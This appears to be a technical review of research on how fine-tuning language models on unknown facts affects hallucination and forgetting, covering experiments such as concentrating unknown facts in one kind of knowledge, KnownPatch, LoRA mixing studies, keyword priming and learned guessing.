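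Gekhman and colleagues' main test had 10,481 questions, which is large for the field. In an unpaired comparison, it could reliably detect differences as small as about 1.9 points, easily enough for the large effects they reported. A test of 1,000 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. A null result on a test of that size is consistent with either no harm or several times the harm that the formula predicts for a 5% unknown share.

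Researchers can compare two models much more precisely by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If the models tend to miss the same questions, this paired comparison removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. An unpaired comparison includes the variance of both scores, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed, to about 32,000.

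Two models tuned from the same base model on nearly the same data should agree more often than Wang's typical pair. If they differed in correctness on only 10% of questions, about 13,000 questions would be enough, and at 5%, about 6,500 would be. These figures assume one fixed answer per question. For models whose answers vary randomly, Wang recommends averaging several answers to each question to reduce the noise further.

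However, two training runs with the same recipe can produce models of different accuracy, and adding test questions does not reduce that variation. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, repeated their tuning runs on fresh random samples of the same type of fact. In several settings the results varied by more than a point, which is larger than the effect of a 5% unknown share. To attribute a 0.8-point gap to unknown facts, a researcher would need several training runs on each side of the comparison as well as a large test.

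The held-out result has a similar weakness, because its 5,848 questions cover only 7 relations. Miller warns that questions drawn in related groups carry less information than the same number of independent ones, and found cases where ignoring the grouping made the standard error about a third of what it should have been. The test is good evidence about those 7 relations but weaker evidence about factual questions in general.

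If harm depends on the number of unknown facts, it should be easier to detect in a large mixture. Detecting the 2.7-point loss predicted for 2,000 fitted unknown facts would take only about 5,300 questions per model, even without pairing. If a well-run test of that size found no loss, that would count against the idea that each fitted unknown fact does the same damage in any mixture, though it could not rule out a loss of 0.17 points.

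### Other models, longer answers and mixed tasks

Reliance on one model has become less of a problem since 2024. Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the setup with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and saw the same late decline. Ye and colleagues used EntityQuestions with five models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They grouped the facts by how often the base model completed them correctly, then trained each model for just one epoch on facts from a single group.

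Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% on test questions of all difficulty levels after training on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, and 57.5% after training on the same number of facts that it had completed correctly between a quarter and a half of the time. On topics outside the training data, the averages were 46.2% and 53.7%. As with PaLM 2, training on partly known facts was more useful than training on the best-known ones.

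The 12-point gap after one epoch and the finding that unknown facts are neutral early in training come from different comparisons, so they do not conflict. Ye and colleagues compared unknown facts with known ones, and on that comparison PaLM 2 also did worse with unknown facts at early stopping. The neutral finding came from removing the unknown facts from a mixed set, which Ye and colleagues did not do. They also found that accuracy peaked at 240 training examples for every group of facts, known or unknown, so some of the loss at 1,920 examples had nothing to do with unknown facts.

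Short answers are a more serious limit. In EntityQuestions, the model gives one name, which is either right or wrong. In a biography, it makes dozens of claims and can leave others out, so tuning could change how much it writes as well as how often it is right. SliCK also compares each sampled answer with a short target, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that it would need adapting for long responses, where no simple match exists.

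Their training data consisted entirely of factual questions, with no summaries, code or translations. The share of unknown facts in the whole dataset therefore always equaled the share within the question-answering task, and the sweep could not separate the effects of the two.

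## Unknown facts concentrated in one kind of knowledge

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of concentrating unknown facts in one kind of knowledge from the effect of their overall share. Gekhman and colleagues could not do this with their fixed sets of 6,142 questions. Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, taught a model about some of them, and then put all the unknown facts into a single kind of question. They concluded that unfamiliarity within one kind of knowledge drives hallucination more strongly than the overall share of unknown facts.

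### Known and unknown by design

Each person in the Biography-Reasoning dataset has four attributes: a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. Darreus Hsiao, for example, was born in 1974, died in 2017 and studied dentistry at Zhejiang University. Each name pairs an English first name with a Chinese surname at random, so the model is unlikely to have read about a real person with the same name.

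The researchers taught the model the known facts through continued pre-training (more next-token training on ordinary prose) on short biographies of 2,000 of the people. Questions about 1,000 of them became the known training examples, and questions about the other 1,000 were used for testing. The model read nothing about the remaining 1,000 people, so every fact about them was unknown. This avoids a problem with SliCK, which can by chance classify a weakly stored fact as unknown.

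But "known" here means that the model has read a fact, not necessarily that it can recall it. The researchers wrote 50 versions of each biography for the people in the known training examples, but only 5 to 50 for the people in the test, to imitate how real facts vary in familiarity. Even a model tuned entirely on known facts answered only 44% to 65% of the test questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Facts that a model has learned weakly may be easier to disrupt, so the losses could be smaller for facts it knows well.

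Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with full fine-tuning for three epochs. By the end, the model could reproduce more than 95% of the known answers in its training set and about half of the unknown ones.

### One attribute made wholly unknown

The baseline model trained on known facts for all four attributes. The researchers then took one attribute at a time and replaced every question about it with the same kind of question about the unknown people. The table shows percent accuracy on test questions. The last column covers real facts from EntityQuestions, on which the baseline scored 19.9%.

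| Attribute made unknown | That attribute, baseline | That attribute, after replacement | Real-world questions, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Major | 51.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by an average of 29 points, which is 54% of its baseline value. It fell by about 1.5 points (2.7%) on the other three attributes and 3.5 points (18%) on real-world questions. Some information about the replaced attribute remained, since accuracy on majors was 24% and random guessing among the dataset's 50 majors would give 2%.

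Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported the same accuracies and conclusions in an earlier preprint with the same title. The relative fall in accuracy on the replaced attribute was between 50% and 60% for all four attributes. The fall on real-world questions varied much more, from 10% to 28%, so its average is less precise.

Dang and colleagues think that known examples protected the other three attributes. A model trained on unknown birth years still trained on 1,000 known universities, but it had no such training for the real-world questions. This is plausible, but the real-world result is weak evidence for it. An unpaired comparison of two models on the 1,000 real-world questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and only the fall after replacing universities clearly exceeds that. All four falls are also measured against the same baseline run, so a baseline score that was slightly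 high by chance would exaggerate all of them.

Accuracy on the replaced attribute halved even though the training set also contained roughly 3,000 known examples about other attributes, so any protection those examples gave did not extend to the replaced attribute.

### Larger models, real facts and other training lengths

The researchers repeated the replacement experiment with other models, other numbers of epochs and real facts. For the real facts, they took 500 questions from each of four EntityQuestions relations and sorted them into SliCK's categories. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy.

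| Model and data | Epochs | Replaced attribute | Other three | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 51.9% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 54% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 53.5% | 1.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 48.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 49.8% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 80.6% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 74.0% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
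| Qwen2.5-1.5B, real facts | 3 | 36.9% | 3.3% | 6.9% |

The two larger models lost more than the small one on the replaced attribute, even though they trained for one epoch at half the learning rate. This may be because larger models fit new facts in fewer passes. These results give no evidence that size alone solves the problem, at least up to 32 billion parameters. The loss on real facts was smaller but still large, at more than a third, which suggests that the synthetic data may overstate the effect somewhat.

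On the replaced attribute, the small model lost about half its accuracy whether it trained for 1 epoch or 20, although by epoch 20 it had fitted more than 95% of the unknown facts. On the other three attributes, the loss was small until epoch 20, when it reached 7.7% of the model's accuracy, or about 4 percentage points. This later loss resembles Gekhman and colleagues' finding that harm appears as the model fits the unknown facts. The loss on the replaced attribute doesn't fit that pattern, and much of it may have come from removing the known examples.

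### Keeping or removing the known examples

Dang and colleagues next varied how much of one attribute was unknown, from 5% to 100%, while keeping the other three attributes fully known. In the KeepKnown setup, they replaced some of the attribute's known questions with unknown ones and kept the rest. In the RemoveKnown setup, they used the same unknown questions but deleted the remaining known questions about that attribute.

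If each of the 1,000 people supplied one question per attribute, the full set had 4,000 questions, and the shares work out as follows:

| Unknown questions | KeepKnown: concentration | KeepKnown: overall share | RemoveKnown: concentration | RemoveKnown: overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1.25% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 20% | 5% | 100% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 50% | 12.5% | 100% | 14.3% |
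| 800 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |

In KeepKnown, accuracy on the attribute and on real-world questions fell slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated the attribute. In RemoveKnown, the model already hallucinated severely at the lowest settings. Trends were similar with the real facts.

The top rows are the most informative. With 50 unknown questions, the two training sets contain the same number of unknown facts and nearly the same overall share of them, so neither the count nor the share can explain why the models behaved so differently. The KeepKnown curve is less useful because the count, overall share and concentration of unknown facts all rise together along it.

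This result is discouraging for the invented mixture whose unknown facts are all medical. Its overall share of unknown facts, 2%, is close to the lowest settings in the table, but its concentration, 80%, is close to the highest. If the same facts were spread evenly over forty tasks, the concentration would be only 2%, where the KeepKnown curve is nearly flat. However, an attribute in Biography-Reasoning is much narrower than medicine, since its questions differ only in the name, and it isn't clear how finely a model would divide up a real mixture.

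### Concentration or lack of practice

RemoveKnown deletes the 950 known birth-year questions, which raises the concentration of unknown facts from 5% to 100% but also removes all the model's practice in recalling birth years. A model trained on no birth-year questions might also do badly on them, in which case the 50 unknown facts would explain little of the poor performance.

The missing control is a run trained on the three known attributes without the fourth. Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with known facts present in both runs. When the training data included unknown facts, accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, whereas accuracy stayed stable in the run without them. This is good evidence that unknown facts caused the decline in their experiment, but Dang and colleagues report no equivalent comparison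 for an attribute without any known examples.

Some of their other results suggest that lack of practice is not the whole explanation. Performance on real-world questions also dropped more under RemoveKnown, and losing practice with invented birth years should have little effect on how well the model answers a question about the capital of a real district. The model did train on fewer known facts in total (3,000 instead of 3,950 in the top row), which may have had some effect. In the experiment that replaced a whole attribute, the other three attributes kept the same known examples, but accuracy on them still fell after 20 epochs.

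A better test of concentration would spread the 1,000 unknown questions evenly across the four attributes, 250 to each, instead of putting them all in one. The set would still have 3,000 known questions and an overall unknown share of 25%, but the highest share in any one attribute would drop from 100% to 25%. Dang and colleagues don't report this comparison either. Their evidence shows that the overall share is a poor guide to harm, but it doesn't establish that concentration itself causes the harm, rather than a shortage of known examples of the same kind.

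How to repair a mixture depends on which problem it has. If the problem is too little practice, adding a modest number of known medical questions might be enough, even if unknown ones still outnumber them. If the problem is concentration, the developer would have to add known questions until the unknown ones were a minority, or remove the unknown ones.

The amount of training can also change the harm, even when the composition of the data stays the same. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers used the questions as running text in a second round of continued pre-training, again with one attribute wholly unknown. Accuracy on that attribute fell by an average of about 5 points. It fell by about 37 points when they cut the batch size from 16 to 1, which meant sixteen times as many updates on the same data. With ten times as much data at the original batch size, it fell by about 63 points.

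Dang and colleagues suggest that the number of updates alone may be responsible. Smaller batches also make each update noisier, which could also explain the batch-size result. Still, a larger dataset with the same proportions did much more harm here, the opposite of what dilution would do. The added data consisted of more factual questions, so this result may not apply to a developer who adds code or translation.

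### Reasoning tasks and similar wording

Instruction mixtures often require a model to use a fact, not just state it. The researchers therefore wrote three reasoning tasks for each attribute. For majors, the model had to name the field a major belongs to, decide whether two people's majors belong to the same field, or list the letters in odd positions in the first word of a major. The training answers included the reasoning steps, beginning with the stored fact.

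The baseline model was trained on known facts in all 12 reasoning tasks and the 4 direct question tasks. The researchers then switched one reasoning task at a time to unknown facts. The unknown examples all came from that task and, if the tasks were equal in size, made up about 6% of the training set.

Accuracy on the affected task fell by an average of about 31 points, with drops ranging from 6.5 to 58.6. Much of that variation is probably because some tasks are easier to guess than others. Accuracy could not fall far below 50% on tasks with yes-or-no answers. On tasks where the answer was a sequence of letters, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 14.1% for majors and from 65.3% to 15.6% for universities.

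Accuracy on other reasoning tasks changed little. It fell more on direct questions, on average, which surprised the researchers because some of the other reasoning tasks seem more closely related to the affected one. But the average is weak evidence of a general tendency, because most of the fall on direct questions about the same attribute came from two of the twelve models, both trained on unknown majors. Their accuracy on direct questions about majors dropped from 29.7% to 15.7% and 19.0%. Accuracy on those questions was also erratic in other models, rising to 35.5% in one and falling to 16.5% in another that had trained on unknown birth years.

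Dang and colleagues suspected that harm spreads between tasks with similar wording. To test this, they wrote variants of each reasoning task that changed the wording, the meaning or both. For example, if the original asks which of two people died first, asking who died later changes the meaning but hardly any words. Asking the model to identify the individual who died at an earlier date changes most of the words but keeps the meaning.

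| Test task compared with the training task | Overlap in tokens | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Wording made a much larger difference than meaning. Requests for Python code look nothing like short questions about drug doses, so unknown medical facts in a large mixture should do little harm to the model's coding. For the same reason, the coding examples may do little to protect its medical answers, though this experiment measured only how harm spreads.

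### Attention to the name in the question

The researchers propose that attention explains these results. Attention is the set of weights, summing to one, that each layer of a language model assigns to the earlier tokens when the model produces a new one. To answer a question about Darreus Hsiao's major, the model needs to put enough weight on his name. If it puts more on the surrounding words, "What major did … study?", it will tend to name a major, but not necessarily his.

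Dang and colleagues measured the attention on the name just before the model began its answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28. This attention fell as the share of unknown facts in an attribute rose, and fell faster in RemoveKnown than in KeepKnown, much as accuracy did. Training on known facts increased attention on the name. Since attention sums to one, any attention the name loses must go to other words, which would fit the finding that harm spreads through shared wording.

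A correlation of this kind doesn't show that lost attention causes hallucination, so they also intervened. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + 25 L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. L_KL is a penalty that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the outputs of the attention layers have moved from what they were before tuning. With this penalty, unknown facts did substantially less harm to accuracy on the replaced attribute and on real-world questions.

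The explanation fits poorly with one result on real-world questions, where attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. The researchers argue that the penalty also blocks the useful increase in attention that comes from known facts. When they applied it to a model tuned only on known facts, attention to names fell by 9.21% and accuracy by 3.67%. This may explain the lower attention, but not why accuracy on real-world questions improved despite it. A strong penalty of this sort also limits how much tuning can change the model overall, which could reduce the harm for reasons unrelated to names.

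### Known examples at the end of training

If known facts restore attention to names, adding a few at the end of training might undo much of the damage. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They started from a deliberate worst case, training the model only on unknown facts for all four attributes, then added known examples amounting to 5%, 10% or 20% of the total.

They compared each model with one trained on the same examples in shuffled order and one trained only on known facts. With 20% known examples at the end, accuracy on the four attributes was close to the fully known model's, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher. Even with 5%, KnownPatch did substantially better than shuffling.

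The patched and shuffled models trained on the same data and differed only in its order, so the overall share and the concentration of unknown facts were the same for both. Concentration alone therefore can't predict the harm, even if it predicts it better than overall share does.

KnownPatch also helped when the late examples covered only three of the four attributes. It reduced hallucination on the fourth, for which the model had seen only unknown facts. This is further evidence that lack of practice with known facts about an attribute doesn't fully explain the hallucination. In the first experiment, by contrast, accuracy on the replaced attribute halved despite thousands of known examples about the other three. Those examples were mixed in throughout training, so timing may explain the difference.

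KnownPatch needs only a small set of verified known facts, an advantage over remedies that mix known facts or ordinary instructions throughout training. However, these tests measured how well the model recalled old facts. A developer who wanted the model to learn the new facts would also need to check how many it still recalled after the final stage.

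## Surrounding a few new facts with known facts or ordinary instructions

KnownPatch holds known facts back until the end of training. Developers more often mix the new facts with other data from the start and hope that the other data will limit the damage. Researchers have tried this with known facts, rewordings of the new facts, and ordinary instructions about something else.

### Up to ten known facts for each new one

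*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already instruction-tuned, so "unknown" means unknown to that model, not to a base model. The researchers wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and asked the model each one using ten prompts. The model answered 2,732 questions correctly every time and 3,931 some of the time. It never answered the other 14,373 correctly.

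They then trained the model for ten epochs on 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 of the questions it never got right. For each new fact, they added one or ten facts that the model always got right, one or ten paraphrases of the question, or nothing. They used LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible, which added roughly 1.8 million trainable weights to a model of 8 billion.

With ten known facts for each new one, unknown facts make up about 9% of the total (one in eleven), whether there are 10 new facts or 3,000. Adding only paraphrases of the new facts leaves the share at 100%, because the paraphrases cover the same unknown facts.

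All results in the table are percentages. "Facts made worse" is the reported rate at which facts moved to a lower category, such as from always right to never right. Before this training, the model scored 67.7% on MMLU and 38.2% on TruthfulQA.

| New facts | Added for each new fact | New facts learned | Facts made worse | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | 100 | 24.5 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
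| 10 | 1 known fact | 100 | 18.1 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 10 known facts | 100 | 15.8 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 10 paraphrases | 100 | 18.7 | 62.4 | 33.2 |
| 100 | Nothing | 98 | 17.2 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 1 known fact | 100 | 15.1 | 66.9 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 10 known facts | 100 | 18.1 | 65.9 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 10 paraphrases | 100 | 20.4 | 65.9 | 33.7 |
| 3,000 | Nothing | 98 | 23.5 | 57.9 | 29.4 |
| 3,000 | 1 known fact | 92 | 20.2 | 62.3 | 25.7 |
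| 3,000 | 10 known facts | 48 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 26.3 |
| 3,000 | 10 paraphrases | 99 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 30.5 |

The researchers concluded that a mixture of known and new facts works best, though every mixture they tried lowered the TruthfulQA score. Their results support a one-to-one ratio better than a higher proportion of known facts. Adding one known fact per new fact reduced the rate of facts made worse in every set of 10 or more new facts. Adding ten known facts per new fact increased that rate in the sets of 1, 50, 100 and 500 new facts, compared with adding nothing.

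A stricter count is less favourable to adding known facts. After training on 100 new facts alone, the model could no longer answer 314 of the 2,732 questions it had always got right. The number rose to 425 with one known fact added for each new one, and to 618 with ten.

In the bottom rows, the rate fell from 23.5% to 14.9% with ten known facts per new fact. Dilution may not fully explain the drop, because the model also learned fewer than half of the 3,000 new facts in that run. The adapter had room for them, since it learned nearly all of them without the known facts. (Counting facts is a rough way to measure room, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures it in bits per trainable weight instead.) The test is also suspect because the model may have practised many of the answers in training. The run called for 30,000 known facts, but the DBpedia collection, which was also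 the test set, had only 2,732, so the researchers also had to draw on TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions.

### More data also means more training

With ten epochs and batches of 16, training on 100 new facts takes about 70 updates, and adding 1,000 known facts raises that to about 690. Any protection from the known facts has to outweigh the effect of nearly ten times as many updates.

The runs with a single new fact avoid this problem, because even eleven examples fit in one batch, and every run takes ten updates. Adding ten known facts still made things worse. The number of always-right questions the model could no longer answer rose from 5 to 153, and TruthfulQA fell from 35.9% to 32.2%. Each run had only one unknown fact, so the extra damage probably came from the known facts or their short-answer format. A run on known facts alone would have helped settle this, but the researchers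 did not include one.

Adding known facts also didn't preserve the model's refusals. Before training, it declined about 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on one new fact and ten known ones, it declined none. This may matter more for hallucination than the benchmark scores do, since a model that stops refusing questions it can't answer will give false answers instead. Every training example, known or unknown, had an answer, so none trained the model to refuse.

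Known facts helped most when there were few new facts. After training on ten new facts with little or no added data, the model repeated a few answers often, including the French town Alençon, which it gave 9,393 times in about 210,000 responses. The number of different answers fell from 48,136 before training to 22,804 after training on the ten facts alone, and to 36,798 when ten known facts were added for each new one.

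In the runs with ten known facts per new one, the number of always-right questions lost rose from 512 with 10 new facts to 618 with 100 and 1,134 with 500. The share of unknown facts was the same in all these runs, which counts against using the overall share as a measure of risk. The number of updates and the number of known facts also rose, so the runs don't show that the number of unknown facts caused the increase.

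Adding paraphrases of the new facts led to better TruthfulQA results than adding known facts in all twelve comparisons, even though the model saw each new fact more often. But paraphrases usually did worse than known facts on the DBpedia questions, and with 3,000 new facts and ten paraphrases each, MMLU fell to 44.1%.

### One strange text among ordinary instructions

Unrelated instructions are a more realistic filler than thousands of verified facts. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) placed one new text at a time in a stream of Alpaca instructions or Wikipedia articles. They generated 1,320 short texts with Google's Gemini and trained a model separately on each. Every text contained one of twelve keywords, each a colour, place, job or food, such as "vermilion" or "Tajikistan". Some texts stated true facts, but others were fantasies,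 falsehoods or randomly ordered words, so the results cover more than true facts that a model doesn't know.

In the main experiments, the inserted text was one of the eight examples in each batch (12.5%) for 20 consecutive batches with Alpaca and 40 with Wikipedia. The researchers tested Gemma-2b, Llama-7b, two sizes of PaLM 2, and a version of PaLM 2 that Google had already instruction-tuned.

One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also began to use "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this spillover "priming". To measure it, they wrote unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the probability of the keyword before and after training:

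S_prime = average over openings of [P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)]

A score of 1 means the keyword is, on average, no more likely than before. The memorisation score is the same ratio for the original text, using the words before the keyword as the opening. Together, the scores can show whether a remedy reduces spillover or just stops the model from learning the text.

The probability that the model assigned to the keyword in its original text predicted priming better than the seven other properties that the researchers measured before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to cause priming, while more likely ones caused very little. This held across models and for both kinds of surrounding data. The answers to many unknown facts probably fall below this threshold, since the model rarely or never gives them.

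Sun and colleagues inserted the text less often during Alpaca training to test how quickly the effect appeared and whether it survived among more ordinary data. The link between a surprising keyword and priming persisted even at the widest spacing, where the text appeared once every 50 batches, or once in 400 examples. When the text appeared once every 20 batches, or once in 160 examples, three presentations were enough to produce the link.

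These results make it hard to argue that a very low share is safe in itself. The extra instructions may still have weakened priming, because the researchers report only that the link persisted, not that priming was equally strong at every spacing. Priming was much weaker when the openings were on a different theme, which fits Dang and colleagues' finding that harm is mostly limited to similar questions.

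### Priming is not a hallucination rate

A priming score measures how much more likely one word has become, and a hallucination rate measures how often a model's claims are false. The score alone doesn't indicate how much the hallucination rate has changed. If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from one in a million to one in 10,000, the priming score is 100, but the model will still hardly ever use the word. If training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 20% to 40%, the score is only 2, but the model will give that answer twice as often. Training can also produce false answers that don't contain the keyword, which the score doesn't count.

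Priming can still lead to false statements. When Sun and colleagues sampled text from the trained models, the keyword appeared more often when priming scores were higher, and in some cases it replaced an answer the model had previously favoured. But the experiments don't give a rate of false answers to compare with Gekhman and colleagues' results.

### Reducing spillover without losing the new text

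One of the paper's two main remedies changes how the text introduces its surprising keyword, and the other removes some of the weight changes from training. Neither works by adding unrelated data, although the paper's title uses the word "dilute".

The researchers call the rewriting method "stepping stones". If a text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion, the new version first describes the banana as bright red-orange and then as vermilion, which makes "vermilion" less unlikely when the model reaches it. They tried this on the texts that had caused the most priming. For the other method, they compared the weights before and after training, cancelled the largest 8% of the changes, and kept the rest.

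| Remedy | Median reduction, PaLM 2 | Median reduction, Gemma-2b | Median reduction, Llama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancelling the largest 8% of weight changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

Both methods left memorisation scores largely intact, so the models had not simply failed to learn the texts. Some of the reduction in priming from rewriting could be chance, because texts chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower when tested again. But plain rewrites and texts spelling out the consequences of the claim reduced priming less than stepping stones did, so the way the text introduced the keyword probably mattered. The memorisation score is also a limited measure, since a model can complete a memorised sentence without being able to answer a question about it.

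Cancelling weight changes did not harm next-word prediction on Wikipedia. A developer would also want to know whether the model followed instructions as well as before, because some of the cancelled changes came from training on Alpaca.

### Whose answers the added instructions contain

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) compared several kinds of filler mixed with the same new facts. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 9,600 questions and answers drawn from either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. They did not sort each fact as known or unknown, but the original models could answer fewer than 30% of the biomedical questions.

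The added data was either 9,600 general instructions on mathematics, code, translation and similar tasks, or 9,600 texts that the model had generated without a prompt. Every run took 300 updates with 32 new facts in each, which is exactly one pass through the new facts. Unlike in the LoRA study, adding data therefore changed neither the number of updates nor how often the model was trained on each new fact.

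The table shows averages in percentage points. "General loss" is the mean drop across five benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, reasoning, code and academic knowledge. "Gain on new facts" is the improvement on reworded questions about the material the model had just been trained on.

| Added material | General loss | Change on MMLU | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 | −0.4 | 15.2 |
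| Text the model generated without a prompt | 9.2 | −0.8 | 15.6 |
| Instructions with the dataset's answers | 7.5 | −5.3 | 15.7 |
| Instructions with the model's own answers | 3.1 | −0.9 | 15.0 |
| The same, also matching the original model's probabilities | 2.4 | −1.3 | 15.5 |

The added material mostly protected the models' style of answering. It did not work by blocking the new facts, since the models learned about as much in every run. Without it, the models learned to copy the short answers in the new data, and their median reply on the instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. This caused failures on many of the tests, while MMLU scores barely changed.

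None of these benchmarks counts the false claims in open-ended answers, and restoring answer length could even produce more of them. Shi and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that ordinary instructions preserve general behaviour, but they provide little evidence about hallucination.

The instructions with the dataset's own answers are the closest to an ordinary instruction mixture, and they caused the largest drop on MMLU. For SmolLM3, one of the three models, the drops were 18.2 and 12.3 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to fitting answers written in a different style. The dataset's answers may also contain facts that the model doesn't know, which the model's own answers are less likely to do, but the study did not check for this.

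Protecting a model's general behaviour may require different methods from protecting its facts. Shi and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the model close to its original predictions on the new questions themselves, with no general instructions, and accuracy on the instruction-following test still fell by 43 points. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty on a mixture of known and unknown questions, with a lightly tuned version of the model as the reference. It cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2, with almost no reduction in learning. The two studies used different models and training schedules, but they also measured different outcomes, and a test of instruction following doesn't measure recall.

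### How much to add

None of these experiments adds increasing numbers of unrelated instructions to a fixed, verified set of unknown facts and counts the resulting false claims. Sun and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated data in their spacing experiment but measured priming, and Shi and colleagues compared their fillers at a ratio of one to one.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) did vary the amount of old data mixed with new facts, but in continued pre-training. It trained models on new biographies combined with different proportions of the old training data. Even 10% old data preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. For about the same amount of old text, the models forgot noticeably more when half of the people had two biographies each and the rest had none than when the old data covered people more broadly. Repeating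 old biographies is closer to adding known facts than to adding code or translation, so this result does not show that 10% general instructions would be enough.

Developers often don't have the original training data to repeat. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, instead used text generated by the model itself and penalised changes in its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models already close to their storage limit, which could not learn new information without overwriting some of the old.

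Adding data can also help a model keep the new facts. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) mixed random word sequences or generic text into the training data so that the model would remember newly learned facts through later training. Better retention of the new facts isn't evidence that they do less harm to old ones.

General data does not always reduce forgetting, either. *CapTrack* (2026) compares models trained on legal data with and without added general data. The general data reduced forgetting for some abilities and models but increased it for others, especially on measures of how the models behaved and followed protocols.

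## Whether new facts teach guessing or damage old knowledge

Whether extra data can protect a model depends on how unknown facts harm it. One explanation, which goes back to Gao, Schulman and Goldberg, is that training on unknown facts teaches the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. If so, the model should guess mainly on questions it could not have answered anyway, and training examples of other behaviour, such as admitting ignorance, should reduce the guessing.

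The other explanation is that storing new facts disturbs weights that old facts depend on, so the model gives wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. If so, adding examples of refusals would do little to prevent these errors, and adding translation or code examples might not help either. Rehearsing old facts or limiting how far training changes the model's predictions should help more.

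### Copying the answers attached to unknown questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the guessing explanation a precise form. When a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best single guess for all of them is

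P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model facing an unfamiliar question would fall back on the guess that minimizes the total training loss over the unknown training examples. In ordinary instruction tuning, that guess is the distribution of targets among those examples.

They first tested the idea by tuning Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A question counted as unknown if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. Half of the training examples were known and half unknown. In one training set, the targets were spread evenly over the letters A to D. The other set differed only in its unknown examples, whose targets were half B and half C.

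On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Interference with old facts can't easily explain this difference, because the two models differed only in the targets of their unknown examples.

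The researchers then used TriviaQA, where they counted a question as unknown if the base model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. This definition is much looser than Gekhman and colleagues', since a question could count as unknown even if the model answered it correctly five times. As questions became less familiar, a model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" on the unknown examples declined more often.

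A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, but they were not matched to unknown questions. Its answers did not vary with how familiar the question was. To correct a guessing habit, a developer would therefore need to attach refusals to questions the model can't answer, rather than just scatter them through the mixture.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, gave a similar result. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one scored −3. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, but when declining scored 0, it tended to decline them, even though the questions and their correct answers were the same.

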